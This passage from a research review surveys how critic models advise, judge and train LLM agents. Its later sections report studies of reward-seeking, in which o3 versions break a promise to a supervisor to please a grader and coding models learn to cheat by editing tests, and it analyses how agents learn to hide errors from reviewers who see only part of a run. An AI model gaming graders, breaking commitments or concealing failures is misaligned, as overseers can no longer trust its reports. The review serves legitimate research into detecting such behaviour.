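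$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d, \qquad \text{which is positive only if } p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In a pilot on the household game, the agent failed 89% of the time, and the intervention turned 12% of failures into successes and 56% of successes into failures. At those rates, the intervention should help only if the agent fails more than $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, of the time, so the formula predicts a small gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test, the clearest gain was 2.8 points. The same intervention would have greatly lowered the success rate of an agent that failed half the time.

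The reviewer was good at predicting failure. Given one step from a run that later failed and one from a run that later succeeded, it rated the first as riskier 94% of the time. Yet when it intervened on multi-step questions, the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to about 38%. Even a reviewer that predicted failure perfectly and interrupted only the runs bound to fail would have added just 4 to 8 percentage points across three agents. Running the task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11.

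Vasudev and colleagues partly tested interruption rather than advice, because their reviewer only undid the last action or added a general warning that the run was likely to fail. Specific feedback had mixed effects. When they replaced the warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, a Qwen3-8B agent recovered from 50% to 54%, still below its 57% without a reviewer. MiniMax-M2.1 dropped further, from 37% to 25%.

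### When to give advice

Giving advice one step earlier or later can greatly change its effect. Polezhaev and colleagues gave the 4B agent one piece of advice at a fixed step on the supplied-passage questions. The agent succeeded 18% of the time with advice at step 3, 31% at step 4 and 34% at step 5, compared with 22% without advice, so advice at step 3 probably did harm. The best step differed between agents, and the researchers could explain only some of the differences. In airline tasks, for example, advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but advice at step 3 came too late.

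Letting the agent ask for advice avoids the need to find the right step at which to give it, and Caddie's main results used this method. However, Polezhaev and colleagues list four cases in which advice at a well-chosen fixed step beat a single request by 1 to 7 points. The agent's requests were also partly prompted, since its instructions urged it to "consider calling it at least once".

Without such urging, agents may hardly ask for advice. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for when a cheaper Gemini model should consult a stronger one. The cheaper model did the work and could get advice in all but the first and last rows below.

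| When the agent gets advice | Software bugs | Terminal tasks | Telecom support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| At random points | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| When the agent's own model decides to ask | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| At every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| At the start, at the end and when stuck | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| When a learned rule calls for it | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
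| The stronger model does the whole task | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

When the agent decided for itself when to ask for advice, it asked only about once in every two runs, mostly in the last third of the run. The learned rule, ARIA, bases the decision on how far the run has got (four stages), whether the latest output is missing, clean or an error, and whether the advisor has already given advice. It doesn't use the agent's own assessment of how it is doing. The three inputs give $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ possible situations. For each one, ARIA learns from past runs whether asking is worthwhile, counting a success as 1 and subtracting a small penalty for every consultation.

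The best moments to ask for advice depended on the task. In bug fixing, more than half of ARIA's consultations came just before the agent submitted its work, while in telecom support 82% came late in the conversation, before the final delivery. ARIA had an advantage over the general rules because it learned from the same kind of tasks it was tested on. On the more varied terminal tasks, it did no better than the rule of asking at the start, at the end and when stuck.

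The bug-fixing results only partly support Sowietzki and colleagues' conclusion that timing matters more than the amount of advice. An agent that asks at every opportunity uses up its four consultations before the final check. When the researchers raised the limit to ten, this agent's success rate rose from 34.0% to 54.7%, above ARIA's 48.0%, but it used almost twice as many consultations as ARIA. On telecom tasks, raising the limit lowered the success rate.

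Early advice hurt agents in one study and helped them in another. Vasudev and colleagues traced nearly all the harm on multi-step questions to interventions at the first two steps, often because the agent already had the right answer and abandoned it. When interventions were allowed only after step 5, the Qwen3-8B agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 42% to 49% with random interventions and 57% with none. Yang and colleagues found that agents advised by their trained critic changed their plans most in the first fifth of a run, and that this helped them avoid pointless exploration. The results probably differ because the untrained agent used by Yang and colleagues did poorly on its own, so an early change of plan was unlikely to do much harm, and because the critic told it what to do instead.

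### Helpful advice without good judgement

Yang and colleagues trained that critic to imitate GPT-4's critiques. In their method, Critique-Guided Improvement, GPT-4 compares each action the agent is considering with an expert's run. It then writes a critique of whether the action contributes to the task, is possible and is efficient, and adds a grade and a suggested revision. The agent uses these critiques as it continues, and the researchers keep them only if the run succeeds. A small Llama model then learns to write similar critiques without seeing the expert's run.

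This teaches judgement and advice together, but it requires expert runs and a capable teacher. The filter is also crude because it keeps every critique in a successful run, including any that the agent was right to ignore. Caddie needs no teacher and tests each critique separately, but it rewards only helpfulness. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can leave a reviewer's judgement poor.

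In their experiments, a model answered a maths problem, a reviewer judged and criticised the answer, and the first model revised it. One version of the training rewarded the reviewer whenever the revised answer was right. This reviewer became too cautious. It helped keep right answers right but did little to get wrong ones corrected. Another version gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This reviewer got more wrong answers corrected but did not reliably stop the first model from changing right answers to wrong ones.

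To see how this can happen, suppose that 200 of 300 answers are right, and that a call for changes repairs 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 30% of the right ones.

| What the reviewer does | Right answers after revision | Total reward, first version | Total reward, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Calls for changes to every answer | 160 | 160 | 48 |
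| Calls for changes only to wrong answers | 220 | 220 | 60 |

Good judgement gets the most reward under both versions. But a reviewer that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones gets the most reward by approving everything under the first version and objecting to everything under the second, so its reward can rise without its judgement improving. The reward also doesn't reflect whether the verdict was correct when the outcome would have been the same either way, for example when the model can't fix a wrong answer even after the reviewer correctly rejects it.

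Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the reviewer earns a reward $r_{\text{verdict}}$ of 1 for judging the original answer correctly, whatever happens next. In the second, it also earns $r_{\text{revised}}$, which is 1 if the revised answer is right:

$$r_{\text{stage 1}} = r_{\text{verdict}}, \qquad r_{\text{stage 2}} = r_{\text{revised}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}}.$$

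A penalty in the second stage keeps the reviewer close to what it learned in the first. With a 3-billion-parameter model on competition maths, accuracy rose from 36.9% without a reviewer to 48.6% with one, and 82.8% of the reviewer's verdicts were right. With CTRL, an earlier method that rewarded only helpfulness, accuracy was 46.1% and 69.3% of verdicts were right. When Xi and colleagues kept both stages but removed the protection for judgement from the second, accuracy was 47.3% and 77.7% of verdicts were right. Better judgement improved the revised answers only a little in this test. The models date from 2024 and used no tools, so the effects may differ in size for agents.

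In Caddie, Polezhaev and colleagues measured whether agents did better with the advice, not whether the reviewer could tell a sound run from a faulty one. The reviewer gives advice when the agent asks and never has to judge whether a run is sound. Its success at advising agents is therefore little reason to trust it to monitor them.

### When the reviewer solves the task itself

A reviewer rewarded for the agent's success can take another shortcut by solving the task itself and telling the agent the answer. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they applied Caddie to maths problems. After a few hundred training steps, the reviewer increasingly wrote out solutions that the agent could follow directly.

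The reward encourages the reviewer to give the agent a solution instead of a hint. If the agent always copies a correct solution, a critique containing one receives the maximum reward of 1, while a hint that leads to success 60% of the time receives 0.6 on average. Within a group of critiques, the solution's advantage exceeds that of a critique with reward $R_i$ by $(1 - R_i)/\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training therefore keeps pushing the reviewer towards solutions, and the agent's success then mostly measures how well the reviewer solves problems.

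Tasks that require tools make it harder for the reviewer to just give the agent the answer, because the reviewer can't supply a fact that nobody has looked up yet. Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge that this can still happen. Once the evidence is in the record, the reviewer can read off the answer, and some of their examples come close to that. On two research questions, Caddie advised the agent to return a particular paper title, which it supplied in full. In a retail task, it named the tool to call and the number of the item to return. All three runs succeeded, which may be all a user wants. But an agent that follows such instructions will also follow wrong ones, as happened with the refund to the wrong card.

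Advice can help a coding agent without dictating the solution. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics trained on high-level critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, without detailed solutions. They raised the share of software bugs that six coding agents fixed by 5.6% to 16.0%, and further tests supported leaving out the detail. However, these critics, unlike Caddie's, had a strong model to learn from.

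## Why does feedback help in one setting and fail in another?

Caddie's reviewers raised success on some unfamiliar tasks and lowered it on others. The effect of feedback depends largely on what the reviewer can see and what the agent does with the feedback. A reviewer that has no information beyond what the agent already has can add little. An agent can also ignore a correct critique, or break something else while acting on it.

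### Reviewers that know the grading criteria

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models use feedback on 7 benchmarks of coding, instruction following, health advice and reasoning. Each model wrote a complete answer, received feedback if the answer failed, and tried again. The results therefore apply more to repeated attempts than to long runs with tools.

The comparison is with independent retries. For a task $x$, write $Y_t$ for the model's attempt number $t$ and $F_t$ for the feedback on it. Pass@K and Seq@K both measure the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds, but they differ in what the model sees before each attempt:

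$$\text{Pass@}K:\; Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \text{Seq@}K:\; Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, Y_1, F_1, \dots, Y_{t-1}, F_{t-1}).$$

DoVer's tests lacked this kind of control.

In their central comparison, Yen and colleagues used five models on 30 reasoning tasks, each with a rubric, which is a list of requirements that a grader checks. They took the requirements that the first attempt failed and counted how many the best later attempt satisfied.

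| What the model saw before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the task (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier attempts and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier attempts and critiques written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier attempts and critiques written with the rubric | 73.8% |

Models repaired twice as many requirements when critiques were written with the rubric as when they were written without it. Critiques written without the rubric were no better than plain retries. A stronger reviewer wasn't necessary, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 repaired the most requirements, 77% and 76%, using critiques they wrote themselves with the rubric. For these two models, the critiques also changed from probing questions to direct instructions. The other three models received questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose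 from 31–44% to 70–75%.

However, a critic that has read the rubric also reveals part of what the grader will check, and some of that is hard to guess. In one task, the assistant coaches women in strength training, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The assistant should refuse, but under the rubric the refusal passes only if it explicitly gives the user's gender as the reason. A critic without the rubric would have little reason to object to a refusal that mentioned only the team.

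So these results are encouraging for a supervisor who knows what a good result looks like but can't produce one. A supervisor who doesn't know is closer to the critic without the rubric. Zeng and colleagues' training critiques also relied on privileged information like the rubric.

### Checking the result as well as the transcript

A reviewer can also get new information by inspecting the state of the device after the agent has finished. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), an agent reported that it had switched on a computer's "Do Not Disturb" mode, but its screenshots didn't show whether it had. The reviewer looked at the live desktop, saw a notification still on display and concluded that the agent had failed. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three video clips when the user had asked for one. Two reviewers passed the run, but a third, which read the device's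 media store, did not.

Access helps only if the reviewer looks for the right information. In the flight example, a reviewer that opened the reservation and found the Thursday flight would approve the run unless it also opened the fare rules.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) gave a critic this kind of access while an agent was partway through a task. The software copies the environment at the current step. The critic, which is the agent's own model, is told to stop pursuing the task and check the work against the live state, reading whatever it needs but changing nothing. It then writes a critique covering unmet requirements, untrue claims and obstacles, and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "incorrect", the critic adds one corrected action for the agent to take next. If the critic finds nothing wrong, the agent continues without a message.

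Li and colleagues compared this critic with three other kinds of help. For each kind, they trained a separate program to decide whether to intervene and at which step. The table gives the percentage-point change in score for an agent based on Gemma-4-31B. In each cell, the first figure is for going back to an earlier step after the run ended, and the second is for intervening during the run.

| Help | Personal-app tasks | Household tasks | Online shopping |
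|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with a copy of the environment | +2.2 / +0.2 | +5.6 / +2.7 | +5.1 / +4.2 |
| The agent's own reflection | +0.8 / +1.0 | +8.0 / +1.8 | +2.6 / +0.2 |
| Next action chosen by a stronger model | +1.9 / +1.5 | +5.5 / +3.1 | +4.6 / +3.7 |
| Advice based on notes about past failures | +4.5 / +4.6 | +10.7 / +8.1 | +5.5 / +5.8 |

The critic helped in all six cases, but advice based on notes helped more in every one. The notes describe mistakes the agent made on other tasks, so they too contain information that the current transcript lacks.

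Some of the critic's gains may also come from giving the agent a second chance. When the software returned the agent to a well-chosen step and let it continue without a message, the score rose by 4.6 points on household tasks and 2.4 on shopping. The ability to look things up helps only if the critic uses it. On the app tasks, a critic based on Qwen3.6-35B averaged 1.06 model calls per review, compared with 3.02 for Gemma, so it probably gave most of its verdicts without looking anything up.

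Advice often helped most at a different point from where the agent went wrong. In the app runs that advice could turn from failure to success, the first error usually came in the last third of the run, but advice helped most in the middle. Advice also helped less at steps that a judge had labelled incorrect than at steps labelled correct. In app runs that would otherwise have succeeded, each of the four kinds of help lowered the success rate when given at a random step, by up to 14 points with Gemma and 32 with Qwen.

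Li and colleagues didn't test the same critic without access, so their figures don't measure how much the access contributed. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. They had one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, pick the best of five recorded runs. On 36 terminal tasks with both passing and failing runs, it picked a passing run 24 times when it read transcripts and 30 times when it ran checks in a copy of the final environment.

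These two methods also differed in more than access. In the second, one instance of the model first lists the task's requirements without seeing the agent's work, so the agent's account can't narrow the goal. The scoring may also favour this method. Sun and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied runs had passed, and a method that sorts runs into five grades produces more ties than one that gives fine-grained scores.

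*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of feedback to a working agent. A cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work of seven coding models before the software accepted it. The reviewer could run its own checks in the agent's workspace but couldn't change the work. Its findings raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on terminal tasks and 3.9 to 6.6 on software bugs, depending on its instructions. Showing the reviewer the full transcript, rather than only the agent's changes, improved results on terminal tasks, made no consistent difference on bugs and lowered human ratings of visual work.

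In one case, an agent had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, and its version passed all the tests it had run. The critic tried a transaction that produced a negative number and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original format has none. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it.

The agents could have run that test themselves, since they had the same access. When the software prompted them to recheck their own work, the best version of this self-review gained 6.0 points on terminal tasks and 6.2 on bugs, but it raised the cost by about 50% or more over an unreviewed run. The separate critic added 13% to 25% to the cost on terminal tasks and at most 4% on bugs. So a fresh reviewer seems to contribute something besides access, perhaps because it doesn't share the agent's assumptions about what needs testing.

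### When the agent doesn't use the feedback

Even precise feedback can fail if the agent can't use it. Yen and colleagues gave four models up to five attempts at each of 40 programming problems. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Model | Independent retries | Told only that the code failed | Shown the failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 33% | 89% |
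| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 33% | 33% | 46% |

The models performed similarly when they simply retried, but when shown the failed tests, the best solved twice as many problems as the worst. Sonnet also gained a lot from being told only that its code had failed, presumably because it could work out the reason itself. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs outside coding, the gain from independent retries had almost no correlation with the gain from feedback (−0.08).

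Some of the weaker results occurred because models resubmitted code that had just failed. On the two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous failed attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet and Gemini. In one case, the failed test called a function by a name that was not in the problem statement. Sonnet renamed its function and passed. Qwen submitted the same code three times. On its fourth attempt, it wrote that the problem seemed to contain "a copy-paste error" but kept the old name, and on its fifth it went back to its original code.

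A model can also revise its answer without doing what the feedback asked. Claude Opus 5.5 compared 842 revisions with the feedback that had prompted them and judged that 22% met none of the requests, 34% met some and 44% met all. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, kept rewording its refusal to the netball player but cited the team in all five attempts, although its critic had read the rubric.

Revisions that met every request often failed too, because they broke something that had been right. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems, and its review had to meet 18 requirements. Its five successive attempts failed four, three, two, one and one of them. The last attempt fixed the remaining fault but rewrote content that the rubric required it to leave unchanged, so GPT-5.2 never passed.

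This problem grows with the number of requirements. In the reasoning tasks, the best later attempt broke about 2% of the requirements that the first attempt had met. If a revision had an independent 2% chance of breaking each of 17 satisfied requirements, it would break at least one about 30% of the time. A reviewer that checks only whether the agent fixed the last complaint would miss these failures.

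A model that readily follows feedback can also be misled by it. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. They had a model write one critique arguing for the right answer and another arguing for a wrong one, and defined the answering model's suggestibility as the difference in its accuracy between the two conditions. On a ranking task, GPT-5 scored 82% alone, 100% with truthful critiques and 26% with false ones.

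More suggestible models tended to gain more from stored critiques of earlier examples, with a correlation of 0.40. Llama 4 Scout was the least suggestible and improved least. The questions were short, and a critique that argues for one option nearly reveals the answer, so agents on long tasks may be harder to persuade. But a reviewer's false alarms can do more damage when an agent accepts corrections more readily.

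### Why small models repeat a failed call

Most agent software records a failed tool call word for word, adds the error message and asks the model to continue. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this record makes small models more likely to repeat the mistake. The experiments used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than those in the other studies here.

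In a simulated office, Gumaan chose a call that was bound to fail, such as one with a missing argument, and computed the probability that the model would write it, before and after the failure appeared in the record. When the model chose among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the model always took its most likely next word, it never produced the failed call beforehand, but reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards.

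The record contains both the text of the call and a message that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also measured the probability when the reply to the call was neutral ("Call recorded"). With $C$ for everything in the record before the call, the two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral}) - \log \pi(a \mid C),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{message}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral}).$$

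Together, the two effects changed the probability by an average of 17.4 in natural logarithms, where each unit multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The copied text accounted for 14.5 of this, or 83%. The error message added the remaining 2.8, perhaps because it names the tool and the argument again, whereas a correction should have reduced the total. When the task was to repair Python programs, error messages did push the models slightly away from the faulty code, but having that code in the record had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

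Changes to the wording had little effect. Cutting the error message to a category name, adding a hint that named the correct argument, and adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls made no clear difference to the probability. Quoting the failed call inside the error message raised the probability by 0.7. Replacing the call with a short description of the error lowered it by 13.2, which removes most of the effect. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit comes from removing the call's text.

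Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 office tasks on its own, again always taking its likeliest next word.

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| The record kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaced the call | 33% | 16% |
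| The software deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| The record kept both, but the software blocked repeats | 42% | 8% |

Models repeated their mistakes most often when the failed step was deleted. Deletion puts the model back in the same situation in which it made the mistake, so a model that always picks the most likely word will repeat it. Some randomness in the model's choices should weaken this effect.

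But reducing repeats didn't increase the number of tasks solved. Blocking repeats left success unchanged, and replacing the call with a description may have lowered it, though the difference is only two tasks. Only the instruction raised success. It had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why it worked. This model often wrote prose when it needed to make a tool call, and rearranging the record can't fix that.

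### How much history to keep

Applying Gumaan's remedy to every agent would be a mistake. Within each model family he tested, the effect was weaker in the larger model, and he didn't test any model near the frontier. In Yen and colleagues' coding tests, Sonnet and Gemini had all their failed attempts in view and never resubmitted one unchanged.

Removing the text of earlier attempts can hurt larger models' performance. When Yen and colleagues replaced those attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on health questions, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on the reasoning tasks, but barely changed on instruction following or coding. This is probably because a model revising a long answer needs to see which parts were already right, and a summary may leave them out. A failed tool call, by contrast, usually contains little worth keeping.

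When a small model keeps repeating a call, the software can replace the call with a short note about the error or block the exact repeat. For a larger model revising a long answer, keeping the earlier attempts in full is the safer default. As for wording, the clearest gain came from critiques informed by the grading requirements, and better phrasing can't make up for not knowing those requirements.

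## What happens when agents are trained on a reviewer's judgements?

An agent may not retain feedback on one attempt when it starts the next task, but training can make the improvement last. Caddie trains only the reviewer, while other methods use the reviewer's judgements to train the agent.

### Learning to explain one's own mistakes

Zeng and colleagues call their method CAFT. It trains an agent on an expert model's critiques $c_t$ and corrected actions $\tilde a_t$ for the mistakes in the agent's own runs. The usual way to use a correction is to put it in place of the mistake. CAFT keeps the mistake in the record. Write $h_t$ for the record before action $a_t$, $\rho$ for a fixed message saying that a coach has flagged the last action, and $\circ$ for joining texts. The agent reads $q_t$ and learns to write $y_t$:

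$$(q_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} (h_t,\; a_t) & \text{if the action was correct} \\ (h_t \circ a_t \circ \rho,\; c_t \circ \tilde a_t) & \text{if it was a mistake.} \end{cases}$$

At step 3 of the flight run, the agent would see its own offer followed by the coach's message. It would learn to write "I offered a change before opening the fare rules" and then open the rules, but it would have no coach after training.

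The table shows success rates on new tasks in τ²-bench's airline and retail support and in the WebShop store. Gemma 4 31B was the expert throughout, so in the rows for that model it reviewed its own runs.

| Agent and tasks | Untrained | Corrected actions only | Critiques only | CAFT (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, support | 42.4% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
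| Gemma 4 31B, support | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, support | 47.8% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, shopping | 43.1% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, shopping | 42.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, shopping | 53.1% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, shopping | 24.3% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

CAFT beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight cases, by 8.4 points on average. Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on shopping accounts for much of that average. The other seven gains average 5.6 points.

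Agents trained only to write the critique also did better every time than agents trained only on the corrected action. A critique often implies a correction, so this result doesn't show that corrections are useless. For instance, the expert's instructions for WebShop include the example critique "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", which strongly implies that the agent should select the color first.

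When the expert lost its privileged information, the three smaller agents' success on support tasks fell by 7.5 points on average, much as critiques lost their value in Yen and colleagues' tests when the critic hadn't read the rubric. All three agents still did 2 to 10 points better than before training. A reviewer with no answer key can still improve an agent, at least in a domain with a written policy to check against.

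Gemma 4 31B also played the customer in the support tests and judged some of the agents' messages, so the agents may have learned to suit that model. That can't explain the whole benefit, because WebShop scores purchases against fixed requirements and the gains there were similar or larger.

Training agents to copy the expert's successful runs was less reliable than CAFT. It worked slightly better for two of the three smaller agents on support tasks, but on WebShop, agents trained this way succeeded only 15% to 19% of the time, less often than untrained agents. They had picked up the expert's habit of searching without learning when to stop and buy.

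### Reviewers that learn alongside the agent

An agent that has learned from its mistakes will make different ones, to which the old critiques no longer apply. Zeng and colleagues therefore collected new runs from the trained agents and had the expert review them. This second round added an average of 5.3 points on WebShop. On support tasks, two agents improved and two got worse.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, go further and train the reviewer continuously. In their method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and the reviewer reads the attempt together with its score $s_0$. It writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again once with each. The agent's reward is its new score $s_1$, while the reviewer's reward is the improvement, measured on a scale that stretches near the top:

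$$r_{\text{reviewer}} = \ln\!\left(\frac{1 - s_0 + 0.1}{1 - s_1 + 0.1}\right).$$

The reviewer receives a reward of 0.05 for raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15, but 0.29 for raising it from 0.90 to 0.95. This encourages it to look for the subtle faults that remain once the agent is good. On WebShop, the share of critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% early in training to 42% late in training, while the share that gave general guidance fell from 62% to 9%.

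The next table gives scores for an agent based on Qwen3-4B. The first column is for ordinary reinforcement learning without critiques, in which the agent attempts a task repeatedly and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

| Tasks | No reviewer | Frozen reviewer | Reviewer trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
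| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search questions | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

The agent did worse on two kinds of task with a frozen reviewer than with no reviewer. Li, Jiang and colleagues blame stale feedback, but lack of skill could also explain the result, because ECHO's reviewer starts from the same base model as the agent and never learns to review if it is frozen. The training curves are better evidence of staleness, since on WebShop the agent with the frozen reviewer did well early on and then fell behind. With a second, larger model, the agent did worse with a frozen reviewer than with none only on the science experiments.

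ECHO trains the agent on attempts made with access to a critique, so the agent might do well only when it has one. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to preserve the benefit when there is no critique. A single model acts as both agent and reviewer. After the agent revises its work in response to a critique, the software removes the critique from the record and trains the agent on the revision as if it had been given only the task.

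Some parts of the revision make sense only as a reply to the critique, so ICRL gives each token $y_t$ a weight. With $q$ for the task and $c$ for the critique,

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid q,\, c,\, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the flight agent would open the fare rules with probability 0.9 after a critique and 0.3 without one. If we treat that choice as a single token, its weight is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Looking up the reservation gets full weight because the agent would do it anyway. This makes learning cautious, since the steps that the critique changed most get the least weight at first. The weights rose during training as the agent became more likely to take such steps without a critique.

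When tested without critiques on shopping, household and search tasks, agents trained with ICRL scored 5 to 8 points higher on average than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that also learns from critiques, came within about a point of ICRL, so most of the gain seems to come from using critiques in training at all. Removing the weights lowered a wider average that included mathematics by 2 points.

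Lin and colleagues also kept the agent fixed and swapped reviewers. Critiques from their trained 8B model helped the agent about as much as those from the untrained Qwen3-32B, and were between a quarter and a ninth as long.

In both methods, the reviewer is rewarded for raising the agent's score. ECHO's instructions tell the reviewer to treat the official score as "absolutely correct and final". Li, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if the score is biased or incomplete, the reviewer may learn to exploit it and the agent may inherit the fault.

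### Agents that work for the grader

An agent that wants a high score behaves the same as one that wants to do the task properly, as long as the score rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour follows those beliefs.

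They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, the two preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often a model does $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the developer wants the opposite. The measure is

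$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader wouldn't work, because a model that reads that the grader likes something may reasonably infer that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In the main test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can complete the coding task only by breaking the promise.

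| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wants the task finished | Broke the promise, believing the grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did with the first belief, so that belief didn't make it less honest. The second belief made it keep its promise, even though in that condition it had also learned that its developers preferred that it finish the task. Results were similar in a test about falsifying reports. In one published transcript, chosen as an illustration, the model recalls that leadership treats deception as a failure, considers admitting that it can't finish, writes "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and breaks the promise.

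The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during training, whether they conflicted with the wishes of users, those of leadership or invented European laws. The differences in influence among those other authorities changed little. On two of the four main tests, however, the growth was uneven.

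The method was checked on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence that training on a score can produce a model that aims for a high score, but it comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare kinds of supervision, so the results don't show whether an agent trained on written critiques would become more or less reward-seeking than one trained on test results.

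### When the reviewer sees only part of the run

A preference for the grader does most harm when the grader can be fooled. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the case in which people rate an agent's runs but see only part of them. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$ and $O(s)$ the part that the reviewer sees. The reviewer can't tell which run lies behind that part, so they weigh the possibilities $s'$ by how likely they think each one is, $B(s' \mid O(s))$. The rating is therefore

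$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a working installation is worth 5, a failure that the agent reports is worth 0, and a failure that it hides is worth −2 because the user finds out later. The reviewer reads only the log. If the log shows no errors, the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked and a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure.

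| What the agent does after a failure | What the reviewer sees | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | An error message | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the error | A clean log | −2 | $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times (-2) = 3.6$ |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors, even if nobody intends this and the reviewer suspects that some clean logs omit failures. With these values, hiding an error gets the higher rating unless the reviewer suspects that more than $5/7$ (about 71%) of clean logs omit a failure.

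If half of all installations fail, an agent that reports its errors is worth 2.5 on average but gets an average rating of 1.8, while an agent that hides them is worth 1.5 and gets 3.6. A reviewer who knew each agent's habits wouldn't misjudge them this way, since a clean log from the first agent always means success. But an agent's habits change during training, and the reviewer's beliefs about them may be out of date.

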